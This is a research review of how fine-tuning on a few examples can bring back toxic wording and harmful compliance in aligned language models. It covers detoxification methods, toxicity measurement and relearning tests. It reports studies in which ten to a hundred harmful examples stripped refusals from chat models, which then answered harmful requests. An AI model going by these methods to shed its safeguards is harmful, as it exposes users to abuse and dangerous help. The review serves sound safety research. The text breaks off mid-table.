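# Few-example fine-tuning and the return of toxic style in aligned language models

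## How toxic language is suppressed and measured, and what its return could mean

In research on language models, toxic language means insulting, hateful, threatening or obscene wording. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, sometimes abusively. They then train it to follow instructions, avoid toxic language and refuse harmful requests, which produces an aligned model. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers the network computes with), or who pays for a company's customisation service, can train it further on a comparatively small dataset. This is called fine-tuning, and it can undo much of the effect of alignment, sometimes with as few as ten examples and sometimes with harmless ones.

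Researchers disagree about what that reversal means. The toxic style may have been in the model all along, only weakly suppressed. Alternatively, a network that can already process English and recognize insults might learn abusive habits from ten examples without having had any before. Distinguishing these explanations requires a careful look at what each stage of training changes and what the usual measurements detect.

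### Where the toxic style comes from

Pretraining has one objective. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An optimiser then nudges the weights so that the token that did come next becomes more probable. For a text $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and weights $\theta$, the loss to minimise is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

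This formula applies in the same way to an encyclopedia entry and a tirade. If insults often follow a certain kind of opening on the web, a good predictor must assign them a high probability after that kind of opening.

The web text used to train language models includes toxic documents. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran a toxicity classifier over the training corpus of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It scored 4.3% of the roughly eight million documents as toxic, compared with 2.1% in an open-source replica of the corpus. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) found similar shares in newer corpora, with 4.1% in Common Crawl, a raw scrape of the web, and 3.9% and 2.11% in FineWeb and C4, which both apply keyword filters. These later figures also count sexual content and illegal activity, so they cover more than toxic wording.

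Even a few per cent of toxic text in the training data is enough for a model to produce toxic language. Gehman and colleagues sampled from five base models without a prompt, and for each model the expected worst toxicity score among 100 samples passed 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. CTRL, a model that takes a control word for the kind of text wanted, produced less toxic text when set to imitate Wikipedia, which suggests that the toxicity comes from the training data. The Wikipedia setting lost most of its advantage when the model was given the opening of an ordinary web sentence. It wrote something toxic at least once in 25 tries for 44% of non-toxic openings, compared with 48% for GPT-2. Continuing GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic documents lowered its rate from 48% to 23% for non-toxic openings and from 88% to 59% for toxic ones. The toxicity that remained led the researchers to ask whether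 a model can ever fully "forget" toxic pretraining data.

### What alignment and fine-tuning change

Alignment usually begins with instruction tuning, which applies the next-token loss to pairs of requests and good responses. This makes the model more likely to follow a request with an answer, whereas a base model might produce more requests. Any effect on toxicity is a by-product of training on polite responses.

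Preference training works on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human judgements of which response is better and train the language model to earn a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For a prompt $w$ with a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, it minimises the average of

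$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid w)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of where it started, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model favours the polite continuation over the toxic one by more than it did at the start. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied it to GPT-2 medium with a set of 24,576 such pairs and cut the model's average toxicity score on very provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. The formula contains only output probabilities. A network can satisfy it by dismantling whatever produces insults or by steering around it, and the loss comes out the same.

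Refusal training uses the same tools on harmful requests, with a refusal as the target response. It teaches the model which requests to refuse, and may not change how it words its other responses. "Detoxification" covers any training or editing meant to make a model produce less toxic text.

Fine-tuning then goes back to the next-token loss. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change of weights $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

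$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta),$$

where $s_i$ is the standing instruction that the model operates under, $u_i$ the user's message and $a_i$ the response to imitate. No term in the sum rewards keeping old behaviour. If the examples happen to pull against politeness or refusal, nothing pulls back.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction $BA$, so that the network computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a correction with $B$ and $A$ of rank 8 has only 65,536 numbers to train, about 0.4% as many. Because the original weights don't change, any abusive vocabulary a LoRA-tuned model produces comes largely from weights that were there before. That alone does not show that the model already had a *tendency*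 to abuse, because even a polite model must encode what insults are to recognise them.

### Toxic wording and harmful help

Toxic style and compliance (answering a harmful request instead of refusing it) can occur separately. A model can explain credit-card fraud in courteous, well-organised paragraphs, or refuse the same request with an insult.

Many of the best-known results on broken safeguards concern only whether a model complies with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it violated the policy. They used this scale to show that fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to strip the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a polite tone does not lower an answer's score. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning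 on language model toxicity*, studied toxicity after ordinary fine-tuning. Evidence about compliance does not simply carry over to toxicity, or vice versa.

Toxicity and harmfulness fall together when a developer trains against both. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, scored them separately for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open model. The base model scored 0.77 for toxicity and 3.84 out of 5 for harm, while the aligned chat version scored 0.00 and 1.00, the lowest possible values. This doesn't show that they would also return together, because both can fall without sharing a mechanism.

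### The instruments and their blind spots

The standard test of toxic style uses prompts that Gehman and colleagues built from 100,000 sentences of web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half. The model receives the first half and writes up to 20 tokens, which a classifier scores for toxicity. Researchers commonly run each prompt 25 times and report the highest toxicity score, averaged across prompts, and the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation.

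Detoxification studies often use only a "challenge" subset, which has 1,199 prompts in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Gehman and colleagues counted 1,225 prompts that drew a score of 0.9 from all five of their base models. The subset is deliberately harsh, which makes differences between models easy to see but doesn't show how often a user would meet abuse. The prompts are also half-sentences, unlike conversation, so an aligned model may score well on them and behave differently in a chat. Partly for this reason, *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) uses 2,546 prompts that had drawn toxic replies in real chat logs.

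Nearly all of these numbers come from one classifier, Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" enough to drive people from a discussion. When Gehman and colleagues checked it by hand, it agreed with their judgements on 88% of human-written documents and 80% of GPT-2's output. They treated the score as a probability. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. They argue that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, so a score of 0.7 does not correspond to any particular share of readers who would object.

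Their review of 241 papers also reports that the classifier over-flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs and mentions of gay identity, and misses hatred that relies on background knowledge. It scores each text without information about who is speaking to whom. Fine-tuning that makes a model swear cheerfully will therefore probably register as a return of toxicity, while fine-tuning that makes it politely bigoted may not register at all. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that developers use Perspective both to filter pretraining text and to grade the resulting model, so the grade repeats the filter's errors.

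The classifier used to measure toxicity has also changed. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the original prompts in February 2023 and found 11,676 toxic ones, compared with 21,744 in the published data, because Jigsaw had retrained the classifier. Rescoring a public benchmark of 37 models changed 24 places in the ranking. A before-and-after comparison is therefore reliable only if the same version scored both sides. This will soon be impossible to check, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the end of the service at 31 December 2026. Detoxify, the most used open substitute, was trained on Jigsaw's data and marks profanity as toxic whatever its tone. Llama Guard, another substitute, takes its definition of harm from a written policy, so the definition depends on who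 writes the policy.

Refusal benchmarks pair a list of harmful requests with a judge, often another language model, as in Qi and colleagues' study. They measure whether a model will help with those requests, but they don't test whether it answers harmless questions abusively, because the list contains only harmful requests.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) gives a standard statement of the idea that alignment is shallow. It holds that models acquire their knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches them which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a base model, and *LIMA* used 1,000.

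The claim at issue here goes further than the original hypothesis. It holds that politeness and refusal are also a thin layer over the pretrained distribution, which persists underneath and reappears wherever something disrupts that layer. This does not follow from the original hypothesis, because being easy to add does not by itself make a manner easy to remove.

The hypothesis has critics even in its original form. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that performance on reasoning tasks keeps improving as fine-tuning examples are added, and call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think the problem is vague terms such as "knowledge", and they propose a measure. Let $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$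 be the length of the shortest program that, with access to the weights $\theta$, scores at least $\delta$ on task $T$. The hypothesis is then that many tasks which would need a very long program on their own need only a short one given a pretrained model. In their experiments, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some tasks. But reaching the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or gigabytes, and later training cut that by several orders of magnitude. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, so toxic style remains to be measured this way.

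Chen and colleagues froze the body of the base Llama 2 and trained only its last linear layer, which turns internal states into word choices, to imitate the chat version. Toxicity fell from 0.77 to 0.00 and harm from 3.84 to 1.00, matching the chat model's scores. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 3.7% to 14%, well short of the chat model's 23%. So a very shallow change is enough to suppress toxic and harmful output, but not to match the chat model's reasoning. The experiment doesn't show whether Meta's own training made a shallow change. Tuning on a small dataset can also increase toxicity. In the same comparison, Llama 2 tuned on the *LIMA* examples had a toxicity score of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for the base model.

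### Three readings of an easy return

If an aligned model turns abusive again after a handful of examples, alignment may have bypassed the toxic style and left it intact. Lee and colleagues hold this view of DPO. If it is correct, the components that promote toxic words should look much the same before and after alignment, and the style should be able to return without any toxic training data, through harmless fine-tuning or a direct adjustment inside the network. Ten examples of one kind of insult should also bring back threats and slurs that were not in the examples, at about the base model's rate.

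Alternatively, alignment may have weakened the toxic style without destroying it. In that case, the components that produce the style should themselves be damaged. Fine-tuning on toxic data should revive more of the style than fine-tuning on harmless data, which should revive little. The model should still relearn the style faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

Alternatively, the style may have been gone and the model may have quickly learned it again. If so, fine-tuning on harmless data should not bring it back. Toxic examples should restore it no faster than they would teach it to a comparable model that never learned to write abuse, and the resulting toxic text should resemble the new examples more than the base model's output.

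The first two readings describe suppression, which makes a behaviour rare but leaves the mechanism behind it in the model. The last describes removal of that mechanism. *SoK* (2025), a survey of "unlearning" (methods meant to make a trained model lose particular content), classifies the methods by whether they aim for suppression or removal. It treats suppression as the more practical goal because complete removal is hard to guarantee.

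### The relearning test and the recovery fraction

To find out which one a method achieved, researchers use a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the treated model on a little data and measure how fast the behaviour returns. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) run this test on detoxified models with either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 clean ones. If toxicity returns, the clean version is more informative because its data contain no abuse to copy.

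Researchers often take recovery as proof of suppression, as *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) does for factual concepts. For facts, there is a good argument for this. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) split a set of unlearned facts in two, retrained the model on one part and tested it on the other. Nobody can work out the year the World Health Organization began from the dates of unrelated events, so a model that recovers the year after retraining on those dates must have kept it. Retraining restored 88% of the model's pre-unlearning accuracy.

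Toxic training and test examples are not independent in this way, because training a model on one insult also teaches it to write others. Even factual examples can fail to be independent, as Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They took a model that predated the test data and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors. Its accuracy rose on questions about other invented authors, of whom it could have known nothing. The fine-tuning in a relearning test can therefore raise a model's score even when there is no hidden knowledge to recover.

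The remedy is to compare against a control model that is trained without the unwanted data from the start and then goes through the same fine-tuning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses such a model as the ideal, which should not recover the content when fine-tuned on harmless data. *UNO* (2025) made the comparison for image generators. On handwritten digits, the models treated to forget a class regained less of it than the control did, but on celebrity faces every treated model regained more. For toxic style, the control would be a language model pretrained on text without abuse. Such a model is expensive to make, and its training data would still contain any abuse the filter missed.

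Studies also need a common scale for how much came back. The recovery fraction is the rise in toxicity after fine-tuning, divided by the reduction that alignment had achieved:

$$R = \frac{t_{\text{fine-tuned}} - t_{\text{aligned}}}{t_{\text{base}} - t_{\text{aligned}}},$$

where each $t$ is an average toxicity score on the same prompts from the same version of the classifier. In Lee and colleagues' experiment the reduction was 0.453 − 0.208 = 0.245. If fine-tuning then pushed the score to 0.40, $R$ would be 0.192 / 0.245, or about 0.78. A value of 0 means that nothing returned and 1 that the model is back at the base level. It can exceed 1, and it becomes erratic when alignment had reduced toxicity only slightly.

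Deeb and Roger's "Recovery Rate" is the ratio of two accuracies after retraining, so it differs from the recovery fraction $R$ despite the similar name. On four-choice questions, a model that had recovered nothing would still guess 25% right. If the original model scored 60%, the Recovery Rate would be 0.42, while the recovery fraction would be 0. Neither measure alone distinguishes a model that relearned abuse from scratch from one that never lost it, since both can reach $R = 1$. Comparing the number of examples each needed to get there with the number the control needed is more informative.

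## Aligned chat models fine-tuned on a few harmful examples

The best-known evidence that a little fine-tuning can undo alignment is an October 2023 study of compliance with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models that their developers had trained extensively to refuse such requests, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained each on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. The requests came from Anthropic's public collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, and none appeared among the 330 test instructions. The table gives the average harm score, where 1 is a refusal and 5 is full compliance, and the share of answers that scored 5.

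| Model | Measure | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Average harm score | 1.13 | 4.75 | 4.71 | 4.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answers scoring 5 | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 chat | Average harm score | 1.06 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 4.54 |
| Llama 2 chat | Answers scoring 5 | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and did almost as much damage as fine-tuning it on 100. Llama 2 needed more examples. It complied fully with half of the test instructions after ten examples and with about 80% after 50, and another 50 made no difference.

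The change went well beyond the requests in the training data. The test spans 11 categories of prohibited use, including malware, fraud and political campaigning, and ten single requests can hardly cover them all. After 100 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harm score had risen in every category. Only 27 of its 330 answers then scored below 5, and since each category has 30 instructions, every category had at least three answers that scored 5. The examples changed the model's behavior in a general way, more like teaching it a rule to answer every request than giving it a stock of harmful facts.

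Qi and colleagues concluded that alignment as practised at the time makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary datasets with nothing harmful in them weakens refusal, though much less. Their results are weak evidence about toxic style, because Perspective rated only 17 of the 100 harmful answers as toxic. Most of the training data was harmful in content but unremarkable in wording, and training a model to imitate such answers is unlikely to make it abusive.

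### Were the biases uncovered or taught?

In the same month, Bhardwaj and Poria (2023), in *Language Model Unalignment*, proposed fine-tuning a model on a small harmful dataset as a diagnostic tool, to break its safeguards and see what they had been hiding. They fine-tuned ChatGPT (the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) on 100 harmful questions with detailed answers and tested it on 700 others. It gave harmful answers to 19 of them before fine-tuning and 615 (87.8%) afterwards. Six open models, which they trained on 1,960 examples, averaged 91.4%.

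A GPT-4 judge rated ChatGPT's harmful answers 9.7 out of 10 for helpfulness. A hundred examples cannot teach a model enough to answer that well on so many subjects. The knowledge must have been in the model already, so "uncovered" seems the right word for what fine-tuning did to it.

To test for bias, Bhardwaj and Poria wrote 101 questions about politics, race, gender and religion, meant to elicit opinions or stereotypes. ChatGPT gave biased answers to 12 of them before fine-tuning and 57 (56.4%) afterwards. Biased answers rose from 11 to 75 for the Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, and from 10 to 65 for the one with 13 billion. The 64% figure in the abstract covers ChatGPT and Llama 2 together.

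The paper treats these as hidden biases that the fine-tuning exposed, and its Vicuna results provide a rough control. Vicuna is a family of open chat models trained on other people's conversations with ChatGPT, with no safety training of its own. Four Vicuna models gave 47, 65, 72 and 45 biased answers before harmful fine-tuning, and 61, 66, 63 and 34 after it. If the harmful examples had taught bias, all four counts should have risen, and the one that started at 45 had plenty of room to rise. Instead, a large rise appeared only in models that had safeguards before fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the training data for three of the four Vicuna models also included 10,000 ordinary conversations, which may have diluted the effect.

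However, some of the questions force a choice, such as between two politicians, so any direct answer counts as biased. A model that had only learned to answer every question would score badly even if it chose at random. This may explain why ChatGPT's biased answers rose from 2 to 20 out of 20 on politics but only from 6 to 8 out of 20 on gender. One of the gender questions asks which of two jobs people most commonly associate with men, which a model can answer accurately by reporting a stereotype without endorsing it.

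Most of the models preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and on race and religion they assigned probabilities along familiar stereotypes. Random choice would not explain such a consistent pattern, and the harmful how-to answers used for fine-tuning are an unlikely source of it. The associations were therefore probably in the models beforehand, and the fine-tuning changed how readily the models state them. The experiment doesn't show whether that readiness was new or already present but hidden, since a model must encode stereotypes, like insults, even to reject them.

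Bhardwaj and Poria don't claim to recover the model as it was before alignment, since alignment may have changed it irreversibly. They also found that increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to about 2,000 exposed nothing further, and suggest that by then the fine-tuning was changing ChatGPT more than revealing what was already there.

### Results for newer models

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Other groups reported similar results at about the same time. Yang and colleagues used 100 harmful examples, Lermen and colleagues used LoRA, and Zhan and colleagues used a company's fine-tuning service. The more pressing question is whether developers have since made refusal harder to remove.

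Small open models mostly stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on a few harmful examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six models released in 2024, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, on 100 harmful examples each. Before fine-tuning, the models refused 91–100% of harmful test requests. Afterwards they refused 0–6%, and Llama Guard rated 84–98% of their answers unsafe. Refusal and safety ratings disagreed on 9,653 of the 91,090 answers scored in the study. In 92% of those cases, the model had not refused in any recognisable form but its answer was still safe.

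Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, found more variation. They compared six fine-tuning methods on four open models, using 390 harmful questions in 13 categories, with a harmful answer and a refusal for each question. They then tested the models on 1,900 other questions and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three judge models classified it that way. Four of the methods, including LoRA, train the model to imitate the harmful answer. DPO trains it to favour the harmful answer over the refusal. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) does both by adding a comparison of the two answers to the ordinary next-token loss. They also ran full fine-tuning as a check. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for the most informative cases.

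| Model | Before | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4 (9 billion) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.80 |

The starting scores are high partly because the test includes milder questions, such as requests for legal, financial or health advice. With LoRA, 13 examples, one from each category, were enough to break the safeguards of every model except Google DeepMind's Gemma 2, which hardly changed even with all 390. ORPO did break Gemma 2's safeguards, and left it with a higher share of unsafe answers than any other model trained that way. The researchers suspect that the models vary so much because their safety data differs, but the developers have not published that data.

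Resistance to fine-tuning therefore depends on the method as well as the model, and a model that withstands one method may fail completely under another. ORPO changed less than 1% as many weights as full fine-tuning but did more damage to Gemma 2, so the number of weights changed is a poor guide to the change in behaviour. None of the models in these two studies has more than 14 billion parameters or is a current flagship, so the results may not hold for today's largest models.

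### The symmetry objection

People often conclude from results like these that because ten examples can turn a refusing model into a compliant one, the compliant model is the real one and the refusals were superficial. For toxic style, the same reasoning would imply that the abusive model is the real one and the politeness was superficial.

But the argument works equally well in reverse. If a similarly small dataset turns the compliant model back into a refusing one, the same reasoning implies that refusal is the real state and compliance the surface. These conclusions contradict each other, so ease of change alone cannot establish which state is more fundamental.

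A single example can reverse the effect of harmful fine-tuning, at least for refusal. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 100 harmful examples, which raised its share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then fine-tuned it on one example of a refusal, and the share fell to zero. For Mistral, the share rose from 23.6% to 98.5% and then fell to 16.4%. For Qwen2.5, it rose from 12.1% to 98.8% and then fell to 10.0%, so both models ended slightly safer than they began. One refusal example was still enough when the models had been fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful examples.

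Llama 3.1 could still write database queries after the repair, so the score of zero did not come from refusing everything. In runs where the training data combined harmful examples with this task, the model scored 97.3 on the task before the repair and 97.1 after.

The number of examples needed to remove or restore refusal doesn't show which state is deeper. If it did, refusal would seem deeper, since one example restored it and the studies that removed it used ten or more. But Zhang, He and colleagues chose that example from 256 candidates with a search that favoured refusals that brought the model closest to its original, aligned behaviour, so a good deal of information about the target went into the choice. Other refusals did somewhat less well. On a Llama 2 chat model that gave harmful answers 95.2% of the time after harmful fine-tuning, single refusals drawn from specific categories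 of harm reduced that rate to between 0.6% and 16.4%.

Models may also learn to refuse from few examples because nearly the same sentence can answer almost any harmful request. One example therefore shows the model nearly all it has to write, whereas a useful harmful answer differs for every request. The number of examples a model needs to learn a behaviour depends on how uniform the behaviour is and on whether the model had it before.

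The order of training matters too. Qi and colleagues mixed refusals into the same dataset as their 100 harmful examples instead of adding them later. GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the most harmful kind of answer 72.1% of the time with ten refusals and 23.0% with 100, compared with 1.8% for the original model. A single refusal added after the harmful examples in the other study therefore worked better than 100 mixed in with them in this one. The models and tests differ, but the contrast suggests that the results partly depend on what a model was trained on last.

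Much of the claim that alignment only suppresses harmful behavior still holds, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) helps to show why. The researchers weakened refusal by fine-tuning models on ordinary data, then found that training on ten refusals reversed the damage from 100 ordinary examples, and 50 refusals reversed the damage from 5,000. Even without retraining, starting each answer with a stock apology cut harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama 3.1 and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Since an apology contains no knowledge about safety, they infer that the internal representations behind refusal had survived the fine-tuning.

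This is the argument for hidden toxicity with toxic style and refusal swapped. If the quick return of toxic style shows that it was never removed, then the quick return of refusal shows the same about refusal, and the natural conclusion is that the network contains the machinery for both. The suppression hypothesis requires only that, not that the toxic state be the model's true one. The symmetry objection therefore rules out describing toxicity as a true self behind a mask, but suppression remains a possible hypothesis.

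Quick recovery does not confirm the hypothesis either, because the model might learn quickly in both directions. A base model that had never learned to refuse would be a good control for refusal. If it needed hundreds of example refusals to reach the refusal rate that a damaged chat model reaches with one, the chat model must have kept some of its earlier training. If one example were enough for both, the recovery would show only that refusing is easy to learn. These experiments also all score refusals or harmful answers, so they don't show whether a courteous tone returns as easily as refusal does.

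### Breaking and repairing with different methods

Repair looks much harder in Zhang, Li and colleagues' comparison. They took Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models that they had fine-tuned on harmful data and trained them on 950 pairs of better and worse answers from a public safety dataset. When Llama 3.1 had been damaged with LoRA, repair with LoRA reduced the share of unsafe answers from 0.74 to about 0.43, which undid roughly four-fifths of the damage, since the original model scored 0.35. Repair with DPO had no effect on the same model. But when the damage had been done with ORPO, DPO reduced the share from 0.76 to almost zero, far below the original level. It also lowered the model's average score on general ability tests by about nine points out of 100.

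Gemma 2 was the hardest model to break and was also hard to repair. ORPO raised its share of unsafe answers from 0.02 to 0.80, and the best repair lowered it only to about 0.41. Where an attack had largely failed, attempts at repair often made Gemma 2 worse, in one case raising the share of unsafe answers by 0.40.

The researchers emphasise that ORPO was the most effective method for breaking safeguards, while DPO was generally the most effective for restoring them. They attribute this to the data. The harmful dataset contrasts specific harmful answers with stock refusals, so ORPO, which imitates the preferred answer, gets a clear signal. DPO lowers the probability of refusing without directly showing the model what to write instead. In the repair dataset, the preferred answer is often just the less harmful of two, so imitating it teaches the model less than comparing it with the alternative.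 This is plausible and explains why the repair data made the well-guarded Gemma 2 worse, but it doesn't explain why DPO couldn't improve the Llama 3.1 model that LoRA had broken.

The 13 examples that broke a model and the 950 pairs that partly repaired one are not directly comparable, so they don't show that these models learn harmful behavior more easily than safe behavior. The 950 pairs are a different kind of data, and few of them may resemble the plain refusals that worked for Zhang, He and colleagues. The tests also differ. A model can refuse every flagrant request and still give an answer that judges dislike to a borderline question about medicine or money. Results also depended heavily on the repair data. With 500 pairs from another public dataset, the first repair of an ORPO-damaged Llama 3.1 lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 0.74 to 0.63.

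A fairer test of symmetry uses the same examples in both directions. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran one on Llama 3.1 by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in their harmful dataset, so that training favoured the refusals. This repaired the model better than either public dataset. They then alternated between breaking and repairing the model for five rounds. Each attack did less damage than the one before and each repair achieved less, until the two scores converged. If the model naturally fell back into either state, the rounds should have increasingly favoured that state. The researchers describe the process as "not reversible", even with identical data. Every round left lasting changes in the weights, and the model ended up between the two states.

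## Detoxified models retrained on ten toxic examples

The experiments with harmful examples measured compliance, but Sepahvand and colleagues tested toxic wording directly in February 2026. They detoxified three base models with several methods, fine-tuned the detoxified models on ten toxic examples and scored what the models then wrote. Their study seems to be the only published relearning test on toxic wording.

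The comparison between methods is the most useful part. If toxicity returned equally after all of them, superficial suppression might be the best that any post-training can achieve. If it returned much less after one method, that limit would apply only to the other methods.

### Five ways to detoxify a model

All five methods used the pairs from Lee, Bai and colleagues' DPO experiment. Each pair consists of a clean and a toxic continuation of a Wikipedia prompt, both written by a language model. A toxicity detector steered the model towards abusive text to produce the toxic continuation.

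DPO trains on the difference between the two continuations. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of that name, drops the preferred text and only pushes down the rejected one. In the notation used earlier for DPO, it minimises the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid w)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

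NPO pushes the model away from toxic text less strongly as that text becomes less probable. Gradient ascent, an older method, reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text without easing off in this way, and the model soon produces gibberish. Sepahvand and colleagues also added the usual next-token loss on clean text to NPO. Like DPO's loss, NPO's loss depends only on output probabilities.

Two other methods change the model's representations, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) to remove hazardous knowledge. For a token in unwanted text, RMU minimises $\lVert h_t - c\,u\rVert^2$, where $h_t$ is the token's representation, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ is a constant that sets the length of the target vector. A second term keeps the representations of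 other text close to the original model's.

Circuit breakers, introduced by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, penalise any similarity between a model's new and old representations of harmful text until the two are at right angles. They don't push the new representation toward a fixed target. Zou and colleagues designed the method to withstand adversarial prompts, and it reduced the average success rate of attacks on a Mistral model from 76.7% to 9.8%. Those attacks manipulate the model's input or internal states, so they don't test resistance to fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

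Neither RMU nor circuit breakers specify what the model should write in place of the toxic text. Representation erasure-based preference optimization (REPO), Sepahvand and colleagues' own method, uses the clean continuation for that. It has two parts:

- On clean text, the model must give the same next-token probabilities as the original. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ measures the divergence between the two sets of probabilities at every token.
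- A small classifier, the discriminator, reads each token's representation in the last layer and guesses whether the token comes from a clean or a toxic continuation. Its error is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$. The discriminator trains to reduce this error while the language model trains to increase it.

The language model therefore minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}},$$

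where $\alpha$ sets the balance. The model could fool the discriminator by making clean text look toxic, but the first term holds the clean side in place, so the toxic representations have to do most of the moving.

This should affect what the model writes because its next-token scores are a linear function of the last layer's representation. If the representations were identical along both continuations of a prompt, the model would predict the same words after an insult as after the clean sentence, and could not continue the abuse. REPO only approximates this, because its discriminator has a single hidden layer of 16 units and a stronger classifier might still distinguish the two kinds of text. The discriminator's strength matters. With a linear discriminator, GPT-2 Small scored 0.240 on web prompts, compared with 0.191 with the hidden layer and 0.512 for the original model.

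A model can produce little toxic text while still representing toxicity internally. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used DPO with preferences from probes, simple classifiers that read toxicity from a model's internal states. Toxic output fell substantially. Yet when the researchers trained with ten probes, other probes could still separate toxic from clean text almost perfectly, scoring 0.994 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

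### How much came back

For the relearning test, Sepahvand and colleagues drew ten toxic continuations at random from the detoxification data and trained each model on them for three passes. In a separate test, they used clean continuations (1,000 according to the main text, 100 according to the appendix). They averaged the results over three runs.

The table shows average Perspective scores for two models, GPT-2 Medium and the 2-billion-parameter base version of Google's Gemma. "Familiar" prompts come from the dataset used for detoxification, and "web" prompts are the challenge subset of *RealToxicityPrompts*, which was not used for detoxification.

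| Model and method | Familiar: detoxified | After toxic examples | After clean examples | Web: detoxified | After toxic examples | After clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 Medium**, original | 0.281 | – | – | 0.513 | – | – |
| REPO | 0.116 | 0.169 | 0.119 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 |
| NPO | 0.143 | 0.202 | 0.148 | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.245 |
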